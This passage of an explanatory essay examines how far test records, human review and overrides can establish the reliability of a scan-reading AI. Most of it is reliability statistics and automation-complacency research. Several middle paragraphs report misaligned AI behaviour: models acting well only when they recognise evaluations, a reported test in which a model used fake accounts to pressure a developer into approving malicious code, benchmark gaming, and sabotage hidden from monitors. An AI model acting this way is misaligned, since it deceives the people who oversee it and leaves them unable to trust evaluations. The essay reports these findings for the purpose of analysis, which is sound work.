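The uniform prior treats an AI that is wrong on half of all scans as being as plausible as one that is almost never wrong, although no hospital would expect a regulator to clear the first. But a more confident prior needs its own evidence, because a short record does little to test it. Suppose a hospital is sure that its AI errs either once in 1,000 readings or once in 10,000. A clean record of 100 readings multiplies the odds in favour of the lower error rate by only 1.09. A clean record of 3,000 multiplies them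 by about 15 if the checkers catch every error, but by only about 2.2 if they catch 30%.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, showed that when the target is very demanding, the conclusion depends almost entirely on the prior. Suppose an engineer wants a 50% chance that a program will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only a thousand. For a clean test to justify that conclusion, the engineer must already have believed the chance was at least 46% in one of their examples, and nearly 50% in another, so the test itself added almost nothing.

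### Software that must almost never fail

Littlewood and Strigini were writing about computers that control aircraft, trains and industrial plants. The most often quoted requirement for critical systems on airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. The even-chance rule applies to running time as well as to separate answers, so someone with no prior knowledge would need to see a system run for a billion hours (about 114,000 years) without failure to give even odds that it will run for a billion more without one.

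In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA reached the same conclusion using standard methods of testing equipment. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, engineers testing one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see it fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years.

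Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't solve the problem. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after programmers removed one bug to less than 0.1% after they removed six. If this trend continued perfectly, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aviation target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that bugs causing frequent failures tend to appear first, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

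A repair can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini note that the damage from a bad fix has no upper limit, so engineers can be confident in the repaired program only after it has run for a long time without failing. The same is true of updates to an AI.

Littlewood and Strigini also considered whether other evidence could make up for the shortage of test time:

- **The maker's history.** If a method has produced five good systems out of five, the uniform prior still gives a one-in-seven chance that the sixth will fall short.
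- **Several versions of the program.** Separately written versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which researchers ran 27 versions on a million inputs and found that they failed together much more often than independent versions would.
- **Mathematical proof.** A proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones.

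Combining these sources gives more confidence than any one alone, but Littlewood and Strigini thought the gain would be modest. If engineers built an ultra-reliable program, they would not know they had succeeded until it had been in use for a very long time. Butler and Finelli saw two choices, accepting a lower standard of reliability or giving up on measuring it by experiment, and found neither "very appealing".

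An error rate of one in a thousand is much easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculated that even a very demanding target becomes testable if a system receives few inputs in normal use and testers can run them much faster. A hospital could probably run an AI on thousands of archived scans overnight. But Butler and Finelli add that testers must also check each answer, which often takes longer than running the program. This would be the hospital's main difficulty, because experts would have to re-read the scans or wait for biopsies. Butler and Finelli's pessimism applies more fully to harms that must almost never happen, such as an AI agent sabotaging the systems it works on.

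### How long a decline can stay hidden

A good record can also go out of date. Suppose the AI's error rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, and the hospital wants to detect this by comparing a sample of readings from before the change with one from after it. The standard formula for the number of readings needed in each period is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% in a test for change in either direction, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real doubling. The hospital would need about 23,500 perfectly checked readings in each period, and would expect to find about 24 errors in the first sample and 47 in the second.

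A panel reading 100 scans a month would take nearly 20 years to check one sample. If perfect checkers re-read every scan, the hospital would need about ten weeks for each period. Meanwhile, patients would receive 10 more wrong readings a month than before. If the checkers caught only 30% of errors, each sample would need about 78,500 readings.

Even those larger samples are enough only if the checkers catch the same share of errors in both periods. If the AI's error rate doubled while tired or overconfident checkers went from catching 50% of errors to catching 25%, the hospital would record the same number of errors as before. If the same people reviewed every scan, the number of errors they missed would triple, from 5 a month to 15.

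Larger failures are much easier to detect. Detecting a rise from 0.1% to 1% takes roughly 1,100 perfectly checked readings in each period, and a software fault that made 10% of readings wrong would show up in fewer than 100. A modest monthly sample can therefore warn a hospital of a breakdown but is a poor way to detect gradual decline.

### Accurate records that mislead

An accurate record can still be a poor guide to future errors, partly because the cases may change. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability is always specific to an environment, and that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. Suppose again that all 10 monthly errors fall among 200 scans of an unusual type, an error rate of 5%. If the hospital opens a new clinic and starts receiving 1,000 such scans among its 10,000, the AI will make 50 errors a month. Its overall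 error rate will be five times as high, although the software is the same.

Clustered errors can mislead even when the mix of cases stays the same. A random sample of 3,000 scans would contain only about 60 of the unusual type. If all 3,000 were read correctly, the rule of three would support an overall error rate below 0.1%, but for the unusual scans it would only support a rate below 5%. To support 0.1% for those, the hospital would need 3,000 unusual scans, all correctly read, which would take 15 months to collect at 200 a month. Similarly, if 5% of scans show a bleed, the same sample would contain about 150 bleeds, and a perfect record on those would only support a miss rate below 2%.

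Checkers may also miss more errors on the inputs where the AI makes more of them. Littlewood and Strigini's explanation for why separate programs fail together is that some inputs are harder, and this could apply equally to a person and an AI reading the same blurred scan. A detection rate measured on ordinary errors would then overstate how often checkers catch the errors that matter most.

The third problem is that a system may behave differently under test. A scan reader may do unusually well because it was trained on the test images. More capable models may recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and recognises 90% of them. Only 300 of 3,000 clean tests would then be evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, and the bound on its error rate would rise from 0.1% to 1%. If it recognised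 every test, a clean record would be equally likely whether or not the model was safe, so the record would provide no evidence of safety.

Evaluators already disagree about how to interpret such results. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether they did so because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) finds it hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game companies' alignment benchmarks, which measure whether models behave as intended.

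### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

These problems all arose in a dispute over how much Anthropic's evidence showed. In August 2026, the company published a report on the risk of catastrophe from its models, including the risk of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the blog ai.rud.is, noted that the company had raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and had disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automated filter. A filter that isn't working raises no alarms, so the lack of alarms during those months was not evidence of safety.

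Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It gives four grounds: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, how the company trained its current models, and tests of their behaviour. Each ground alone supports only a conclusion of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they could justify more confidence, but less if they share a weakness. For example, if models often recognise when they are being tested, both the record of earlier models and the test results for current ones would be weaker evidence. The report lists evaluation awareness among its limitations.

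METR, an organisation that assesses dangerous capabilities and behaviour in AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) in October. The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

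In the scan example's terms, the reviewers doubted *d*. If a company's methods might miss serious misalignment, finding none is weak evidence that there is none, however many tests the company runs. The reviewers could still agree that the risk was low because a model with limited capabilities can do only limited harm, whatever its aims. That reason will weaken as models become more capable, and a longer clean record gathered by the same methods won't make up for it.

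Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. The reviewers say the company redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions during the publication process.

### What evaluators and regulators add to testing

Tests alone leave much uncertain, so evaluators combine them with other evidence. In June 2026, METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Claude Mythos 5 but could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It therefore also considered the trend across earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic. From this evidence, it judged that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks.

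Experience after release is another source of evidence. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) counted weeks of public use without major incidents as a reason for more confidence. Public use provides far more cases than any test, and they are real. But the lack of incidents is better evidence against obvious failures than against sabotage, which a capable model would try to hide.

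Evaluators can also examine evidence from inside the company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of AI agents used within Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Later in the year, Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data on how much AI was speeding up its research. Using this data, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

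Inside access makes evaluators better informed, but everyone else may have to take their word for what they found. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Cotra argues that it is too early to talk of auditing companies' safety claims, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control.

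Regulators of older safety-critical software have dealt with the limits of testing for longer. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software while noting that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini describe how aviation authorities declined to set numerical targets for software errors, because no available method could confirm that software met them, and relied on guidelines for good practice. Other authorities ask developers for a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system meets its goals, with evidence for each step.

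Littlewood and Strigini report that the British nuclear industry's guidelines never allowed plant designers to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good its record. A plant that needed greater safety had to get it from separate protection. A hospital could adopt a similar rule by planning for at least one wrong reading in a thousand, even after several clean years, and keeping a second test for patients whom a missed bleed could kill.

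## Deciding when to overrule the AI

When a radiologist and an AI read a scan differently, the radiologist has to choose which answer to report. The AI's general error rate doesn't settle the choice, because the radiologist is looking at one particular reading that seems wrong. Some philosophers hold that when a source is right more often than a person, its answer should replace that person's own judgement. Others hold that it should count as one strong reason among several.

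### Letting the AI's answer replace one's own

The first view is called preemption. The philosopher Joseph Raz developed it to explain political authority, and Linda Zagzebski adapted it to belief. Lackey's *Experts and Peer Disagreement* recounts Zagzebski's example of a driver at a red light. A driver who accepts the law's authority may know she is in a hurry, but she stops without weighing that against the law. A radiologist who treated the AI this way might still see a suspicious bright patch on a scan, but wouldn't weigh it against the AI's "no".

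Raz's track-record argument for preemption is that anything short of full deference to a more accurate authority leaves a person making some mistakes they could have avoided. Suppose they first make up their own mind, then give the authority's view some extra weight whenever the two differ. They err only as often as the authority in cases where the extra weight changes their answer, but as often as before in cases where it doesn't.

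Yes-or-no readings make the argument easy to check. Suppose the AI is right 99% of the time and the reviewer 90%, and their errors are independent. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

- AI right, reviewer wrong: 0.99 × 0.10 = 9.9%, or 990 scans in 10,000
- AI wrong, reviewer right: 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.9%, or 90 scans in 10,000

The AI is right in 990 of the 1,080 disagreements, or about 92%. This figure hardly depends on whether the AI and the reviewer make mistakes independently. If the reviewer read all 100 of the AI's mistakes correctly, the AI would still be right in 1,000 of 1,100 disagreements, or 91%. If the reviewer made the same 100 mistakes, the AI would be right every time they disagreed.

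A reviewer who knows that they are right in 8% of disagreements might decide to overrule the AI in 8% of them. Unless they can tell which disagreements they are right about, they will on average correct 7.5 readings and spoil 82.5, raising the number of errors from 100 to 175. Zagzebski cites experiments in which people make this kind of mistake and rats don't. If a green light flashes on 75% of trials and a red one on the rest, people guess green about 75% of the time, while rats choose green every time. The rats are right on 75% of trials, whereas people who spread their guesses at random would be right on about 62%.

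### Weighing it with everything else

Lackey defends a total evidence view, on which an expert is an adviser whose testimony people weigh with whatever else they know. One of her objections to preemption is about absurd advice. Zagzebski imagines a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life, and replies that such an order can show that the doctor is no authority. But a patient can recognise the order as absurd only by using what they already know about pills, which preemption was supposed to keep out of the decision. Similarly, a radiologist who rejects an AI's report of a brain bleed because the image shows a knee is weighing the report against other evidence.

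Lackey also finds gaps in the track-record argument. Even if people should always follow a better source, they could do so by treating its word as strong enough to outweigh their other reasons, without setting those reasons aside. And she thinks some policies would work better than constant deference, such as following the source except when one is certain it is wrong.

That policy works only if the person's certainty is very reliable. The 99.9% accurate AI and the radiologist who misreads 3% of scans disagree about 309 times a month. The AI is wrong in about 10 of those cases and the radiologist in about 300. Suppose the radiologist feels certain in 9 of the 10 and in only 15 of the 300. Overruling the AI in just those cases corrects 9 errors but adds 15, leaving 16 errors where the AI alone would have made 10. To do better than the AI, the radiologist would have to be wrongly certain in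 fewer than 9 of the 300 cases.

Lange applies both views to AI and argues that the usual objections to preemption become stronger. Users may assume that a very accurate AI has already considered whatever they noticed, and the AI often shows no hesitation that would warn them otherwise. Christoph Jäger and Katherine Dormandy, among others, object that preemption cuts people off from the grounds of their own beliefs. Lange thinks this is worse with an opaque AI, because a doctor who gives up their own reasoning may get no other reasoning to replace it.

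In Lange's version of the total evidence view, users defer to an AI of proven reliability by default, but withhold or reconsider deference under any of four conditions:

- The question lies outside the domain in which the AI has shown its reliability, as when a hospital uses a tool tested on adults to read a child's scan.
- There is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making the same error.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
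- The user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider. For example, a patient may have received contrast dye an hour earlier, which can look like blood on a CT scan.

The second condition will rarely help a single reviewer, who sees too few errors to notice a pattern. The third is stricter than it may look. A radiologist who makes thirty times as many mistakes as the AI isn't comparably reliable, so their disagreement alone is no reason to overrule it. The fourth will justify most overrides, but it is also the easiest to abuse, because a reviewer who can't see how an AI reached its answer can nearly always think of something it might have missed. It would be safer to ask whether the AI had access to the information. In the radiology case, the AI had access to the bright patch but not to the record of the dye injection.

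On an ordinary scan, the two views give much the same advice. If the AI is right on 99.9% of scans both with and without a bleed, its answer shifts the odds of a bleed by a factor of 999, while the radiologist's shifts them by about 32. Someone who weighed both answers properly would nearly always side with the AI. Jarczewski (2025), in *Making sense of epistemic authority*, asks what duties people would still have towards a better-placed source if they rejected preemption. For an overseer, the arithmetic mostly answers this question, because the source's answer will usually outweigh their own impression whether or not they have a duty to accept it.

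### When the AI says yes and the reviewer says no

Preemption and a simple comparison of accuracy both leave out how common bleeds are. In the earlier example, the AI is right 99% of the time and the reviewer is right 90% of the time. We can assume that each is equally accurate on scans with and without a bleed, and that 500 of the 10,000 scans show one.

| Disagreement | Scans | AI right | Reviewer right |
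|---|---|---|---|
| AI "yes", reviewer "no" | 135 | 49.5 | 85.5 |
| AI "no", reviewer "yes" | 945 | 940.5 | 4.5 |
| All | 1,080 | 990 | 90 |

When the AI and the reviewer disagree, the AI is right 92% of the time. But when they disagree and the AI answered "yes", the reviewer is right 63% of the time. Most scans show no bleed, so even a low false alarm rate means that many of the AI's "yes" answers are wrong.

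*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) uses the term "diagnostic skepticism" for the rule of accepting a "yes" only when both the human and the AI give it, and notes that the rule may do well when a disease is rare. Here it would cut total errors from 100 to 64 but raise missed bleeds from 5 to about 54, a trade few hospitals would want.

The advantage also disappears as the AI improves. With the 99.9% AI and the 97% radiologist, there would be only about 24 disputed "yes" answers a month, and the radiologist would be right in 9 of them.

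The harm from each kind of error matters just as much when the AI answers "no". If a missed bleed is *k* times as harmful as a false alarm, changing a "no" to a "yes" reduces expected harm only when the chance of a bleed exceeds 1/(k + 1). In the table, the reviewer is right in 4.5 of the 945 cases where they would make this change, so changing them all would reduce expected harm only if a miss were more than 209 times as harmful as a false alarm. That might be true if a miss meant death and a false alarm meant a second scan, but it is much less likely if a false alarm meant opening someone's skull. A reviewer worried by a "no" can often order the scan without ordering surgery.

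### How good overrides have to be

In practice, reviewers don't overrule the AI every time they have doubts, so what matters is how well they choose. Before review, the share of wrong readings is *p*. Review leaves the wrong readings that the reviewer misses, p(1 − d), and adds the correct ones that the reviewer spoils, f(1 − p). Accuracy rises only if

p(1 − d) + f(1 − p) < p

which simplifies to

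d·p > f·(1 − p)

Overriding the AI improves accuracy only if the reviewer corrects more readings than they get wrong by overriding correct ones, so more than half of all overrides must be right.

Suppose a radiologist has a *d* of 50% and an *f* of 1%. Over 10,000 scans, they correct 5 of the AI's 10 wrong readings and wrongly change about 100 of the 9,990 correct ones, leaving about 105 errors. This radiologist is not careless, since they found half of the AI's mistakes and left 99% of its correct readings alone.

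As the AI gets better, *f* has to fall in step with *p*:

| AI's error rate | Wrong readings in 10,000 | Highest *f* at which review breaks even, if *d* is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 5.6% |
| 1% | 100 | 0.51% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.05% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 0.005% |

An AI with an error rate of 0.1% makes about 10 mistakes in 10,000 readings. A reviewer who catches half of them corrects 5, so if they also wrongly override more than 5 correct readings, they add more errors than they remove. Staying under that limit takes deliberate care, since accidental clicks alone could use up much of it.

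A hospital can sometimes tell that reviewers are overruling the AI too often without knowing which overrides were wrong. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) prove in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that the final accuracy must be lower than the AI's if people accept less than 2 × (AI accuracy) − 100% of its recommendations. For an AI that is 99.9% accurate, the limit is 99.8%, or 20 overrides in 10,000 recommendations. The AI makes only 10 mistakes in those 10,000, so if reviewers override more than 20, more than half of the overrides must be wrong. Fewer overrides can still lower accuracy, because all of them could be wrong.

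Schoeffer and colleagues also warn that an explanation or a new screen design may raise accuracy simply by getting people to accept more of the AI's answers, even if they are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. With an AI that is right 99.9% of the time, almost anything that discourages overrides, such as making the override button harder to find, will raise accuracy in this way.

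The override condition has two limits. It counts every error equally, so a radiologist who caught 5 fatal bleeds but caused 100 unnecessary second scans would fail the test, even though she might have done a great deal of good. It also describes a reviewer's overrides on average, and some overrides have much better grounds than others. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example. A formula may be very accurate at predicting whether a man will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore it. Campagner and colleagues use "broken leg" for the uncommon cases, such as the patient with contrast dye, in which a person correctly spots an algorithm's error.

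### What happens when people and AI work together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had to report how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well they did together. To compare results across different tasks, the researchers used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

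People with AI did much better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

One set of experiments in the review shows the difference clearly because the researchers used the same screen layout and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying bird photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI's answer.

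The type of task also mattered. Combinations of people and AI lost accuracy when people had to choose between fixed options (*g* = −0.27), as a radiologist does with a yes-or-no reading. They seemed to gain when people created something, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19), but with only 34 comparisons that gain could be due to chance. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

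The results behind these averages vary a great deal between experiments. Choosing the better performer after seeing the scores also makes the comparison slightly harsher than the one a hospital faces, since a hospital has to choose in advance. And people have far more errors to correct when an AI is right 73% of the time than when it is right 99.9% of the time, so a hospital can't use these averages to estimate how large its own loss would be.

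Newer systems have not changed the pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to conduct and continually update a review of research on generative AI. By October 2026 it covered 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments and shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. The researchers checked the agents' work on only 30 papers for each stage.

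Human-AI combinations in the newer review did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The earlier review had found only three such experiments, too few to show anything. The newer result is exploratory, and other features of its experiments might explain it, but it makes sense arithmetically, because a person with a separate job has fewer chances to change the AI's correct answers to wrong ones.

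### Asking a second person

Another option is to have a person and an AI answer separately, rather than asking one reviewer to judge the AI's answer. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) simulated this procedure with more than 41,000 recorded decisions from ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnoses and judgements about faked videos. In all ten, it was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

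Asking an independent second person helped when the AI was right and the first person disagreed. People adopted correct advice that contradicted their own answer only 34% of the time, whereas the second person reached the AI's answer 71% of the time. The procedure did worse when the AI was wrong. People who had first answered correctly resisted the wrong advice 80% of the time, while the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. The procedure still did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of all cases.

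With an AI that is right 99.9% of the time, the procedure helps only if the people are very accurate. It fails when at least two of the three readers (the AI and two people) are wrong. If each person is wrong on 10% of scans and all errors are independent, that happens on about 102 scans in 10,000, while the AI alone is wrong on 10. If each person is a radiologist who misreads 3% of scans, it happens on about 9.6, almost the same as the AI alone.

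So when two such radiologists independently reach the same answer and the AI gives the other, each side has about an even chance of being right. This probably overstates the radiologists' chances, since both may misread the same difficult image. But a single radiologist is right in only about 3% of disagreements with this AI, so one blind second reading, needed for only about 3% of scans, can turn a weak reason for overruling the AI into a reasonable one.

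### Overruling too much and too little

In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* draws on a 2025 paper by the psychologist Tobias Rieger and colleagues to explain why people lower the accuracy of highly reliable systems while trying to improve it. The essay's main explanation is that people responsible for a decision want to contribute to it, and approving every answer feels wrong even when it would be the most accurate policy. People also underestimate how good the system is, even after seeing its accuracy figures, and trust human judgement more than a machine's. The last explanation doesn't hold everywhere, since the Greek teachers deferred more to an AI's harsh mark than to a colleague's.

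An experiment on detecting financial fraud suggests that admitting even a small error rate can make people trust themselves too much. In *The effect of known decision support reliability on outcome quality*, Starke and Baber (2020) divided 36 people into four groups. They told three of the groups that a support system was 100%, 90% or 80% reliable, and told the fourth nothing about its reliability. Only the group told 100% followed the system systematically, and its members classified a median of 100% of cases correctly. In every other group, people with the system did worse than the system alone. The groups were small, and none was told a figure such as 99.9%. But a hospital can't honestly tell its radiologists that an AI is 100% reliable, so it can't rely on that claim to get them to follow the AI.

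The opposite worry, that people follow an AI into its mistakes, is just as well founded. Experiments that deliberately give people wrong advice show this clearly. People do it partly to save effort. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who can either accept the AI's answer or work out their own. If avoiding the effort matters a tenth as much to them as being right, a rational person will work out their own answer only when they are at least 10 percentage points more likely than the AI to be right, so they will sometimes accept an answer they could have improved.

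People may also count the same evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes people who treat an AI's advice as independent of what they already know, even when both come from the same source. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found a similar danger in teams that answered questions with help from two AI systems. Overall, teams passed up correct help more often (3.9% of opportunities) than they abandoned a correct answer because of the AI (1.7%). But when both systems agreed on a wrong answer, teams abandoned a correct one more than 10% of the time.

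In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues found what they call a "dominance trap", in which the AI's large advantage over people discourages them from correcting it. This is compatible with the evidence that people overrule good systems too often, because the same reviewer can miss the AI's errors and also overrule its correct answers. A radiologist with a *d* of 50% and an *f* of 1% misses half of the AI's errors and still makes twenty bad overrides for every good one.

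Whether unnecessary overrides or accepted errors do more damage depends on how often the AI is wrong on the kind of case at hand. If a radiologist corrects half of the AI's errors and spoils 1% of its correct readings, review corrects as many errors as it introduces when the AI is wrong on about 2% of cases. Suppose the AI makes 10 errors in 10,000 monthly scans, all among 200 unusual scans (5% of them). A radiologist who reviewed only those 200 would correct 5 readings and spoil about 2, leaving about 7 errors, while reviewing all 10,000 in the same way would leave about 105. The hospital should therefore worry more about unnecessary overrides on the 9,800 ordinary scans and about accepted errors on the 200 unusual ones.

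An AI's own uncertainty can help overseers decide when to overrule it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment in which people answered 122 test questions on which an AI had low confidence. The AI was wrong on 76 of them. At that error rate, people can change many correct answers to wrong ones and still improve overall accuracy. But the more successful of two forms of AI assistance significantly improved people's accuracy, by 17 percentage points, on the questions the AI had answered correctly, and made no significant difference on those it had answered incorrectly, where people most needed to disagree with it.

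When the AI breaks down, relying on it too much becomes more dangerous than relying on it too little, so a hospital that asks radiologists to defer to the AI still needs a monthly sample of independent readings to detect a breakdown.

### A rule for disagreements

The best single question for a radiologist who disagrees with the AI is whether they have information it lacked. If they don't, and the scan just looks different to them, they are very likely wrong. The table assumes that the AI has a good record on ordinary scans and that the radiologist is less accurate than the AI.

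| What the disagreement rests on | What to do |
|---|---|
| A different impression of the same image, on a kind of scan where the AI has a good record | Defer. If the AI answered "no" and a miss could be fatal, order another test |
| A strong conviction that the AI is wrong, an unusual kind of scan, or low confidence on the AI's part | Ask a second radiologist who has seen neither answer |
| A specific fact that the AI lacked and that would explain its mistake, such as recent contrast dye | Overrule, and record the fact |
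| A sign that the AI's answer isn't about this patient or this kind of image | Ignore the answer, read the scan afresh and report the fault |

If the second radiologist agrees with the AI, the first should accept the AI's answer, because it is then almost certainly right. If both radiologists disagree with the AI, it is about as likely to be right as wrong, and they should choose whichever answer would do less harm if it were wrong, or get a different kind of evidence, such as a repeat scan a few hours later.

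The hospital can test the rule by scoring overrides against later outcomes, just as it scores the AI's answers. It should score each direction separately, since changing a "yes" to a "no" risks a missed bleed, while the reverse risks a false alarm. Where the two kinds of mistake are about equally harmful, more than half of the overrides should prove right. If radiologists suddenly begin overruling the AI 60 times a month, either they have become too suspicious or the AI has become worse, and the hospital can tell which by checking how many of the 60 overrides were right.

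## Staying alert when almost nothing goes wrong

A rule for handling disagreements with an AI is useful only if the reviewer notices something to disagree with. A radiologist who glances at a scan and accepts the AI's negative finding out of habit never applies the rule. Psychologists first studied this problem in aviation, where automation had left pilots watching instruments that rarely showed anything wrong.

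### Watching a machine that usually works

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people on a simple flight simulator. In the main experiment, people steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the gauges for malfunctions. An earlier report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), describes the procedure for 24 adults. Each ten-minute block had 16 malfunctions. The automation usually detected and fixed them, but when it missed one, the person had ten seconds to notice a drifting pointer and press a key. For half the participants, the automation caught the same number in every block, either 14 or 9. For the rest, it alternated between 14 and 9 from block to block.

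People whose automation varied in reliability caught about 82% of its failures, while those whose automation had constant reliability caught about 33%. The difference was clear after about 20 minutes. Both groups had been good at spotting malfunctions when they did the whole job by hand, so the constant-reliability group had the skill. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, that group improved but never caught up with the other.

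The effect depended on people having other work to do. When monitoring the gauges was their only task, they caught nearly all the failures, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. Thackray and Touchstone found something similar in a 1989 study for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, that simulated air traffic control. People detected conflicts between aircraft about as well when a computer aid failed to flag them as when they had no aid.

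More surprisingly, people with constant automation did no better when it missed seven malfunctions per block than when it missed two. The researchers' explanation is that when a machine always behaves the same way, people form an opinion of it early and stop revising it. The instructions may also have lowered the detection rate. The researchers told everyone to concentrate on steering and fuel because the gauges were automated, although they also said that the automation was imperfect and needed supervision. Both groups got the same instructions, so these can't explain the difference between them.

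Automation that misses one malfunction in eight is very unreliable by the standards of a modern cockpit. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, found that more realistic levels of reliability severely impaired people's monitoring. People also got worse as they gained experience with the system, and did worst on the most demanding displays. Bailey (2004), in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, found that the people who reported the most trust in automation were poorer monitors overall. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) had the automation fail only once in half an hour. People who also had other tasks to do were less likely to notice the failure in the last ten minutes than in the first ten.

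In experiments, both students and professional pilots have relied too much on automated aids. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid and some without. When the aid failed to flag a problem, students who had it responded correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those who had only the gauges. Students with the aid also followed about 65% of its wrong recommendations, although accurate gauges contradicted them. In a related experiment, 25 airline pilots missed about half of the problems that the automation failed to flag, and nearly all of the pilots shut down an engine because of a false fire warning. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) describes an experiment by Victor Riley in which a third of the pilots kept using an automated aid the whole time it was failing.

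### Eastern Air Lines Flight 401

On 29 December 1972, a Lockheed L-1011 was approaching Miami when the light that confirms the nose wheel is down failed to come on. The wheel was down, but the light's bulbs had burned out. The crew did not know this, so they climbed to 2,000 feet, set the autopilot to hold that altitude and began investigating the light. According to the National Transportation Safety Board, a pilot probably pushed against the control column by accident, which switched off the altitude hold. The aircraft descended so gently that nobody felt it. A chime sounded when it had lost 250 feet, but nobody responded. The first officer noticed the altitude only seconds before the aircraft hit the Everglades, killing 101 of the 176 people on board.

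The board concluded that the crew had failed to monitor the flight instruments during the last four minutes because the light had distracted them. Everyone in the cockpit could read an altimeter, so they would have recognised the error at once if they had looked. The autopilot had changed mode because of an accidental push, not a malfunction, and the crew still assumed that it was holding their altitude.

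Gawron uses this accident to illustrate a common pattern. In a study of 143 incidents reported to NASA's aviation safety database between 1986 and 1992, the most common lapse in crews' situational awareness was failure to monitor, most often because another task distracted them. Reporting is often voluntary, so the study can't show how often crews fail to monitor. But its findings agree with the simulator experiments, in which people missed failures mainly when they had something else to do.

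### Missing what is rarely there

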